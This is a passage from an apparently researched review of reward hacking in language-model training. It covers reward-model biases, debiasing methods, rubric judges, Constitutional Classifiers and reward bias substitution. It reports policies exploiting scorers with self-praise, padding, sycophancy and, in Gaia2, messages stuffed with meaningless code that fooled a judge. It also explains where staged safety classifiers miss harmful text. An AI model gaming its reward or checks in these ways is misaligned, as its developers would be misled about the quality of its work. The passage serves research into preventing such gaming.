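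Ordinary tests of the policy can also miss gaming if their judge has similar biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained two policies on the instruction task, one with a bonus for self-praise and one without. On a separate test of instruction following, the policy trained with the bonus scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3. But the self-praising policy did slightly better on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, scoring 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge had the same bias that the policy had learned to exploit.

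### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Developers often choose reward models by their scores on benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a high score is a weak guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Skywork-V2-8B led RewardBench 2 when Fein and colleagues found that it favoured confident wrong answers, and when Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that it favoured invented details and triple spaces.

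A benchmark score can also stay nearly the same while a reward model's biases change substantially. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model on counterfactual pairs. Its preference rate for answers full of jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the 20.9% for people, and its preference rate for vague answers fell from about 61% to 38.5%. Its average score on RewardBench dropped by only about 0.9%, so a developer comparing the two versions by that score would have slightly preferred the more biased one.

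Benchmarks can also rank the same reward models differently. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters outperformed one with 70 billion on every benchmark in its comparison except RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Which of the two models to choose would therefore depend on the benchmark, although at most one choice can be right for a given policy.

The experiment by Huang and colleagues is a more direct counterexample, because the policy exploited the judge that did better on a fixed test set. A test set like theirs contains few single-symbol answers, so a judge can do better on it while becoming easier to fool with such answers.

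Measuring particular biases may be more informative than an overall score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) shows example responses from Gemma2 and Llama3 before and after training on a reward model's preferences. The responses became longer, with more bold text and paragraph breaks, consistent with the reward model's biases. But these are selected examples, and finding no bias toward a feature in a pair test doesn't guarantee that the policy won't overuse it. In the best-of-n experiment by Hahm and colleagues, the keyword became more common even though the reward models scored it lower in matched pairs.

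A more direct test would be to train the same policy against many reward models and correlate their benchmark scores with the quality of the resulting policies, as judged by people or by checks that none of the reward models had influenced. The test would need to be repeated with different starting policies, because some are more exposed to a given bias than others. For example, a reward model's bias involving triple spaces could be harmless with a policy that never produces them but a problem with one whose training data contained badly formatted text.

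## Can the scorer be trained or edited to rely less on them?

Developers who find that a scorer relies on an easy-to-produce feature can change its training data or training method, edit the trained model, or combine it with other scorers. All of these methods have reduced some biases in tests. They work best on features that someone has already identified and that the scorer represents separately from quality.

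### Adding examples that contradict the shortcut

Ordinary training data contain too few examples that contradict a shortcut, so developers can add more. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by retraining a reward model on counterfactual pairs, but they first needed a list of biases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, Crome, that needs only a list of the qualities a good answer should have.

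A language model names these qualities for each question, such as accuracy or relevance, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. The rewriting may also change length or style, so these pairs alone could teach new shortcuts. Crome therefore also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the label is a tie. If Δ is the gap between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

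tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points in either direction. The reward model therefore learns not to give an off-topic answer extra points for being longer or better formatted.

The method assumes that a reward model that learns to ignore features such as length in off-topic answers will also ignore them in on-topic ones. The model could instead learn to give all off-topic answers the same score and keep rewarding length everywhere else. The results suggest that the assumption partly holds. On RewardBench, a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B that compares two responses directly was right 87.8% of the time with Crome, 81.2% with ordinary training, and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with random responses to other prompts. When the reward model scored each response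 separately, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0, and Crome did 3.3 points worse than RRM on the harder chat questions.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested inputs altered without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing. Accuracy dropped by 19.8% with Crome and 21.5% with RRM, so most of the sensitivity to wording remained. In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 21.9%, and the rest were ties. This comparison is weaker evidence because GPT-4 has its own bias toward lists and bold text.

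### Training against an adversary

Rewritten answers still resemble ordinary ones, while a policy in training may produce text unlike anything in the reward model's data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for flaws in such text by training a separate policy to exploit the reward model. This policy receives

adversarial reward = R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is between 8 and 12. The formula applies only to responses that R₁ scores above the starting policy's average, and all others earn less. The policy therefore learns to write text that the first reward model scores highly and the second scores very low.

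The researchers keep the responses with an unusually large gap between the two scores. They add about 1,000 of them to the training data as rejected responses, each paired with an ordinary response as the chosen one, and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the search no longer finds flaws.

Before any retraining, the search succeeded against three leading reward models in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases that human annotators checked. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

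Policies trained on the repaired reward models stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the experiment with a gold reward model, however, peak policy quality improved only slightly. The main benefit is that quality declines later, which matters less to a developer who can tell when to stop training. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the policies worse, probably because the examples were too similar to one another.

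The method also assumes that the first reward model is wrong when the two models disagree sharply. It misses any flaw that both share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Separating quality from everything else

Developers can also change the reward model's architecture. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the internal representation of a response into two parts. The score depends only on the first part, which is meant to hold what determines quality. The second is meant to hold everything else, such as length and flattery. Training minimises a weighted sum:

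preference loss + information penalties + reconstruction error − adversary's loss

The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to scores from the first part. The information penalties discourage both parts from carrying more information than necessary, and the reconstruction error penalizes losing information from the original representation that neither part preserves. The adversary is a small network that learns to predict the annotators' choices from the second part. The rest of the model is trained to make those predictions fail, so the second part should contain nothing that predicts preference.

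Yang and colleagues report that their method produces more accurate reward models and better policies than earlier methods on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and flattery. But their objective can't by itself distinguish a shortcut from quality. If annotators chose longer answers more often, the preference loss favours keeping length in the first part, and the adversary pushes it out of the second. The information penalty may remove weak predictors of preference, but it should leave a strong shortcut in place. An earlier method, ODIN, avoids this ambiguity by giving length a separate output, but this works only for features that its designers have specified.

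### Modelling the whole text

An ordinary classifier learns how probable each label is given the text. A generative classifier learns how probable the text is given each label, then uses Bayes' rule:

P(label | text) ∝ P(text | label) × P(label)

In Li and colleagues' version for text, a language model reads a marker for the label at the start of each training example and learns to predict the words that follow. To classify a new text, it calculates the text's probability after each marker and chooses the most probable label. The model still learns the shortcut feature that reveals the label, but it must also learn the other features to reach a low loss, because it has to predict every word.

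On CivilComments, the benchmark of toxic comments, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 53.3% to 61.4%. But overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, so the number of errors more than doubled. Ordinary training that sampled both labels equally often raised worst-group accuracy to 58.1%, with overall accuracy at 90.1%. Equal sampling looks like the better choice for a safety classifier that mostly sees ordinary text.

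Generative classifiers did much better on images. On a set of bird photographs in which the background usually indicates the type of bird, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.2% to 79.4%, and overall accuracy also rose. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, but developers build guard and reward models from pretrained language models, so neither result is strong evidence of how the method would work on those models.

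### Removing a direction from the activations

Retraining takes time and data, so some researchers edit the finished reward model. Fein and colleagues start with a set of activations for long correct answers and another for concise correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a size of 1, gives a direction p that represents length. They then remove that direction from each response's activations h before the reward model computes its score:

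h′ = h − (p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far h extends along p. Suppose a reward model has only two activations per answer, scores them with the weights w = (2, 1), and has the length direction p = (0.6, 0.8).

| Answer | h | p·h | Score before | h′ | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 |
| Same answer, padded | (5, 5) | 7.0 | 15 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 |
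| Short, more accurate answer | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 7 | (1.44, −1.08) | 1.8 |

After the edit, padding adds nothing to the score, and the more accurate answer scores highest. But its lead over the other short answer shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, because the directions for accuracy and length partly overlap in this model. If they were identical, the edit would also remove the reward for accuracy.

In real reward models, projection worked well for length. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the correlation between reward and length in the older DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. In a best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average correlation among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 across the five reward models. Best-of-64 accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. For the AlpacaEval test, Fein and colleagues computed a new length direction from similar prompts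 instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a single direction may not work for every kind of text.

Projection also reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. Each edited model tended to score the direct answer higher on questions it could get right and the hedged answer higher on questions it got wrong. Projection significantly reduced the variation with answer order in three of the five. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, but their test allowed for a loss of up to 5 points.

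The method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not make the reward models agree less with users' wrong answers without also making them agree less with correct ones or causing some other loss. The direction for agreement evidently carries information that the reward models need. Fein and colleagues also think such a simple edit is unsuited to the bias toward particular models' writing styles, because style is entangled with content and can have several sources.

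Removing the whole direction can be too much, even for a suitable feature. A separate test projected out the directions for stated confidence, scaling the amount removed by a strength α. The table shows the correlation between the confidence level a reward model scores highest and that model's ability to identify the right answer.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
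| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full projection doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for both Llama-based models, probably because their confidence directions carried information about correctness. A developer would therefore need labelled test questions to choose the projection strength for each reward model.

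### Editing the reward head

When a linear layer, called the reward head, computes the score, developers can get the same result by changing that layer's weights once. In the example, removing p from w = (2, 1) leaves w′ = (0.8, −0.6), which gives the original activations the scores in the last column of the table.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, use such an edit to remove several directions at once:

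w′ = w − αPw

where P projects onto the space that the directions span. They find each direction from pairs of a sound answer and a flawed one, using only the pairs in which the reward model scored the flawed answer higher. Most of their pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Lawyers wrote or revised the sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw at almost the same length. One kind of flaw was to strip out necessary caveats, and on those pairs one reward model chose the sound answer only 21% of the time.

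For a reward model based on Mistral-7B, the edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws from 67.9% to 90.3%, while the better of two retraining methods reached 84.5%. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, rose from 44.4% to 65.1%. The RM-Bench result isn't fully independent, because the researchers considered RM-Bench results when choosing α. In their published results, accuracy on untargeted flaws dropped slightly for three of the eight reward models, although they write that it improved for all eight.

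The chosen α was above 1 for every reward model, and 2.5 for the one based on Mistral. An α of 1 removes a direction's influence, and a larger one reverses it. In the example, an α of 2.5 would turn the padded answer's 10-point lead over the short one into a 15-point deficit. Reversing the influence may raise accuracy on a test where the feature always marks the flawed answer, but it could also produce the kind of overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found for length. The HARVE experiments did not include training a policy on the edited reward models, which would have been a better test of this risk.

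*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a later method with the same lead author, chooses its edits separately for each dataset. It starts with edits prepared for a fixed list of features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For a new set of responses, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. This ranking doesn't require labels showing which responses are better. Without such labels, though, the method can't distinguish a bias toward length from scores that vary with length because the longer answers are better.

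On a test built from human votes in which style conflicts with preference, average accuracy across five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, a large gain that still leaves them at about the level of guessing. On another benchmark of biases, retraining did better than editing for two of the five models.

The researchers also trained policies on the edited Mistral reward model. The average response from Qwen3-4B grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a judge, rated the quality of the responses at 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited one. A Llama policy's responses were almost the same quality with either reward model, but shorter and less sycophantic with the edited one. Editing a reward model can evidently reduce sycophancy, but the judge's ratings don't show whether the policies also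 became less willing to agree with users who were right.

Feng and colleagues similarly repaired already trained safety classifiers by switching off components that responded to refusals.

### Combining several scorers

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and usually takes the average. If each of k members has errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, then

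error of the average = error of one member × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging four scorers cuts the typical error in half if their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging four scorers cuts it by only 8%, and averaging an unlimited number would cut it by only 11%.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is more cautious than taking the average. If padding raises three scores in a four-member ensemble by one point and leaves the fourth unchanged, the average rises by 0.75 but the minimum may not rise. If padding raises all four scores by a point, the average and the minimum both rise by a point. Using the minimum also means that if a single member wrongly penalises a good answer, that member's score can become the final score.

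Bukharin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. In their own experiments, adversarial training kept policies stable for longer than averaging the ensemble members' scores or subtracting a penalty when the members disagreed. The gap between two reward models' scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the gold reward on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses that the adversarial policy had written. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning about very strange text but mostly adds noise when all the responses are normal.

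Reward models seem to share some kinds of flaws but not others. Responses that exploited one of the Nemotron reward models did not work on the other, so an ensemble of the two should catch many of them. But all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedging and often rewarded agreement with users who were wrong, so combining those five would leave much of both biases in place. Their length biases ran in opposite directions on mathematics, so averaging their scores might partly cancel those biases, though designers should not rely on this happening by chance.

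### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has combined several of these ideas in the safety classifiers that protect its Claude models. Language models generate the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In principle, developers can then produce harmful and harmless examples in the same range of styles. The public datasets from which other guard models learned to treat refusals as safe lacked that balance.

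The first version had separate classifiers for what users wrote and what the model answered. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that efforts to reduce false alarms included recalibrating the thresholds and expanding data augmentation. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

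*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares that design with three successors. The first replaces the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges a response together with its prompt. This should help with answers that look harmless on their own, but it may not remove the refusal shortcut, because the guard models Feng and colleagues tested also had access to the prompt.

The later designs work in two stages to save computing. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a cheap first layer quickly rejected most of the candidates. The average cost is

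cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

As an invented example, if running the second stage on every exchange would add 20% to the model's compute, and the first stage passes on only 5% of exchanges, the second stage adds 1% on average. A linear probe makes a good first stage because it can screen every exchange with almost no extra compute.

Anthropic's production system uses such a probe in the first stage and combines a probe with an external exchange classifier in the second. Of the four designs, it was the most robust against human testers and used the least compute, and its developers consider its refusal rates acceptable. They measured refusals in each system's first week of use, so differences in traffic may explain part of any gap in refusal rates. Robustness against testers is also a broader measure than reliance on easily produced features, and a good result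 doesn't show which features a classifier uses.

The second stage can clear a harmless exchange that the first stage flagged, but it never receives a harmful one that the first stage missed. Its external classifier therefore can't make up for a shortcut that leads the first stage's probe to miss harmful text. To limit such misses, the first stage's threshold has to be low enough that it also flags many harmless exchanges. Fomin's probes were much less accurate on datasets they had not been trained on, which suggests that developers should choose that threshold using text from new sources.

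## Do written rubrics and stronger judges solve the problem?

Developers can write a rubric for each prompt that lists what a good answer should contain, then have a judge check the response against every criterion. This leaves the judge less room to reward length or tone. A strong judge makes far fewer grading mistakes than a weak one, but a policy can still meet more of the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric leaves out.

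### How a rubric becomes a reward

For each criterion k, the judge gives a mark g_k of 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Each criterion has a weight w_k, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

reward = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

A rubric can also list faults, such as a false claim. In one common version, the response earns the weight for that criterion if the judge doesn't find the fault.

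Suppose a user asks why anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the policy answers that changes in blood volume play an important part and that the user should see a doctor. The table shows the marks a careful judge and a lenient one might give; the weights are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood | 5 | 0 | 1 |
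| Lists at least three symptoms | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Advises the user to see a healthcare provider | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The answer mentions blood volume but never makes the required claim, so the lenient judge's extra 0.5 rewards it only for mentioning the topic. Even the careful judge gives 0.2 for advice that the policy could attach to any medical answer.

### A weak judge and a strong one

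In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of question type (medical or science) and judge (weak or strong). The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

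On responses from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, where it wrongly credited one criterion in five.

To find out what training added, the researchers compared saved versions of the policy 25 steps apart. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge marked it as unmet in the earlier version and met in the later one. They then defined

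exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative in one respect, because a credit does not count as exploitation if even one panel model accepts it.

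The rise may partly reflect how the measure works. Once a policy stops improving, it deserves few new credits, so the judge's ordinary errors account for a larger share of the new credits it gets, even if it exploits nothing further. But the weak judge's reward also kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, and ordinary errors at a constant rate wouldn't explain that.

Results on HealthBench, an external test, support the same conclusion. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge reached 0.293 at step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at the end.

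The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's marks with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per field, using the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong judge scored just over 80 in both fields. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel models did, some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

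### How judges misread a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 rejected credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge inferred something the response didn't state, or overlooked a missing reason or qualification. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the topic in place of the precise claim, as the lenient judge does in the anaemia example.

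The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly identical and barely changed during training. A better judge evidently makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

The partial credits are surprising because the grading instructions told every judge to require all parts of a criterion. Rubric writers could split a criterion with two requirements into two criteria. The judge would then have fewer chances to give full credit to an answer that meets only one requirement, though the study didn't test this.

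### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and have it write ten responses to each question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same responses with and without the rubric in view:

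gap = average of [log P(response without rubric) − log P(response with rubric)], per token

If a typical response has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.5. A gap near zero means that the policy now writes without the rubric much as it would with it.

This works as a point of comparison because the policy writes good answers when it is given the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model a reward of 0.75 when the model had the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above about 0.38.

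In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's own reward was highest at or near the end of training, so monitoring it would have given no reason to stop earlier. Longer answers don't seem to explain the result, because answers grew most with the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

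The practical gain was modest. In medical runs with the weak judge and policies of three sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward was highest. The signal also can't detect when the rubric rewards the wrong things, because it compares the policy with responses written to satisfy that rubric.

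### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel's three models judge answers from the untrained model and from the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

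| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A judging error can't explain this disagreement, since the same models preferred the trained policy with the rubric and rejected it without the rubric. The rubrics' content may explain it. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, while less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria that rewarded including something, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

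The policy improved most on the criteria that took the least knowledge to meet. It met 25.6% of the criteria for safety disclaimers before training and 60.4% after, while its rate for specific factual claims rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. Its average answer nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

A bad judge and an incomplete rubric need different fixes. In the anaemia example, a better judge would not have given the 0.5 for merely mentioning blood volume. But even a perfect judge would give full marks to an answer that met all three criteria and then recommended a useless treatment, because the rubric has no criterion against it.

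Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a bound on the damage from missing criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, written and unwritten, and that the judge marks the written ones correctly. The gradient that the rubric produces then differs from the gradient of the true reward by at most

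√(average of ‖∇ log π‖²) × total weight of the unwritten criteria

Here ∇ log π is the direction in which a response becomes more probable. Adding a missing criterion to the rubric lowers the bound, but using a more accurate judge does not. This is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows how much weight is missing from the rubric.

### Are judges without a rubric any better?

Judges without a rubric may also be biased, and in this study their instructions probably favoured the shorter answers. The judges had to rate conciseness and relevance separately before giving an overall rating. The instructions also based the factual correctness score on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 3 for three or four. An answer three times as long with the same proportion of false claims would therefore get a lower mark.

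That seems to be part of what happened. As answers to a given prompt met more of the criteria that asked for content, they contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. Whether the lower mark is unfair depends on the reader. For example, a patient who acts on every statement is worse off with four false ones than with two, regardless of how many others are true.

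On the other hand, the bias that researchers usually find in language models used as judges, a preference for wordy answers, would have helped the trained policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues cite several studies that found this bias. All three panel models also gave the trained policy lower ratings for correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

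No human experts compared the two sets of answers. The experts in this study checked individual criteria, which is weak evidence of whether a doctor would prefer the longer answer as a whole. The disagreement shows that the rubric score no longer matched a general judgment of quality, but how much quality was lost is uncertain.

The result also varies with the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, more than the original rubrics do. Judges with and without HealthBench's rubrics agreed on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% for the original rubrics. The more balanced rubric may explain the better agreement, but it can't explain the smaller fall in quality, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics.

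Training with a stronger judge still reduced the decline in ratings made without a rubric. In medicine, the overall decline was 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it was 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

Developers can also combine a judge with exact checks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Meta in which AI agents carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone. A verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference solution. It uses "hard" checks, which require an exact match, for details like which email the agent replied to. It uses "soft" checks for the wording of a message, where a language model judges whether the message is equivalent to the reference.

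When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as a reward, an agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. These tasks require only one checked action, the final message to the user, so the reward depended heavily on the soft check. The agent filled its messages with increasingly complex code that conveyed no meaningful information, and the judge accepted them. Adding another soft check, for style, stopped the behaviour in later experiments. The researchers report no rates before and after the change, so it is unclear how robust the fix is.

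On 450 hand-labelled attempts by agents carrying out the benchmark, the verifier agreed with the human label 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A language model that judged everything at once agreed only 72% of the time. But the exploit appeared only when an agent trained against the verifier.

A hard check helps most when it tests the quality the judge is supposed to assess. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a system for writing graphics-processor code. The system combines a rubric with a reward for code that runs correctly, so code that looks right but doesn't work gets no reward. Such a check is rarely possible for medical advice or essays.

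### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric becomes less informative as the policy improves. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that once most responses meet a criterion, it no longer separates good ones from better ones. In GRPO, a criterion that every response in a group meets doesn't affect how they compare. The comparison then depends only on criteria where scores still differ, including any on which the judge makes mistakes.

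Rezaei and colleagues therefore add criteria during training. For each prompt, a language model compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It is instructed to distinguish helpful responses from those that game the system, and it turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into about eight new criteria. One fault they hoped to catch was self-praise, in which a response calls its own advice highly relevant and the judge gives it credit for the claim.

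They report improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. Some of their tests, such as AlpacaEval, use judges without rubrics, and GPQA consists of science questions with known answers. Gains on these tests are therefore better evidence of real improvement than a higher score on the rubrics used in training.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to train a model that searches the web and writes long reports. At each step, a language model compares several reports and writes new criteria, including negative ones for gaming it detects. For example, a criterion can penalise reports that copy their sources word for word to make their citations look accurate. Updating the rubrics improved average performance by up to 2 points over fixed rubrics, and the advantage grew during training.

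To limit costs, Shao and colleagues keep only the new criteria on which scores vary most and discard any on which all the reports score the same. This rule can remove a useful criterion, such as one against copying sources when every report in a group does it. GRPO couldn't learn from that criterion in that group anyway, because the scores are all equal. The method can therefore discourage a bad habit only while some reports in a group still avoid it.

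The quality of the initial rubric matters too. In a separate comparison without updates, Shao and colleagues found that training the model with one general rubric for all questions raised its average score by only 0.1 points and lowered its scores on three of the four benchmarks. Training with rubrics written for each question from search results raised the average by 2.0 points.

Two experiments isolate the effect of changing a rubric more directly. *RARE* (2026) trained two copies of a policy that wrote video scripts, one with the original rubric and the other with a revised one. The revised rubric's advantage was 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) used a rubric to diagnose faults in the software around an agent, without changing the model. Keeping the initial rubric throughout gave worse results than having no rubric, perhaps because it kept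 directing attention to problems that earlier changes had already fixed.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies each rubric by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of its existing criteria at every training step. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" then earns a reward only some of the time. The method scores all responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

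The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge it on separate benchmarks. With the full rubric, the score Claude gave the science policy peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria dropped, the score fell by 16.4 points from a similar peak, so dropping criteria mainly helps a developer who trains for too long. Both judges used the benchmarks' rubrics, so comparing them can reveal judging errors but not faults that the rubrics don't cover.

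Yang, Guo and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most. On medical questions, this scored lower late in training than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0% against 28.2%). They suspect that the extra weight concentrates training on the criteria the policy is already learning to game. *DR Tulu* also favours criteria on which responses differ, with better results, but it keeps its original criteria and adds new ones to counter the gaming it observes.

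## Does removing one bias shift the pressure to another?

A developer who corrects a reward model for one bias, such as a preference for long answers, usually checks that the bias is gone. The correction can pass this check but still make the trained policy worse, because training now pushes the policy towards some other feature that the reward model scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They demonstrate it in a training experiment and prove that tests on a fixed set of texts can't rule it out.

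### A small example

Suppose a reward model gives one point each for length, confidence and correctness, although its developer wants to reward only correctness. A policy has three possible responses to a prompt, each equally likely at first.

| Response | Reward | Share after training | Reward without the length point | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, hedged, correct | 2 | 58% | 1 | 33% |
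| B: short, confident, wrong | 1 | 21% | 1 | 33% |
| C: short, hedged, correct | 1 | 21% | 1 | 33% |

Each share is the response's starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. This is the ideal solution under a KL penalty. With β at 1, response A gets a weight of e², or about 7.4, and the others get about 2.7 each.

Removing the length point makes long answers less common, as the developer intended. But the share of correct answers falls from 79% to 67%, and the share of confident ones rises from 21% to 33%, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. This happens because the length point had made one response more common that also happened to be correct and hedged. Removing half of the length point still lowers the share of correct answers, to 73%. Removing the points for both length and confidence would raise it to 84%, so correcting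 only the length bias is worse here than correcting neither.

### Measuring and removing reliance on a feature

Real reward models don't award separate points for each feature, so a developer has to estimate how much a feature contributes. Lamparth and colleagues define *linear reliance* as the set of weights for which a weighted sum of the features comes closest to the reward, by least squares, over the audit distribution:

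reward ≈ g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + …

With Φ for the list of feature values in a response, the weights are

g = (average of ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ × average of (Φ × reward)

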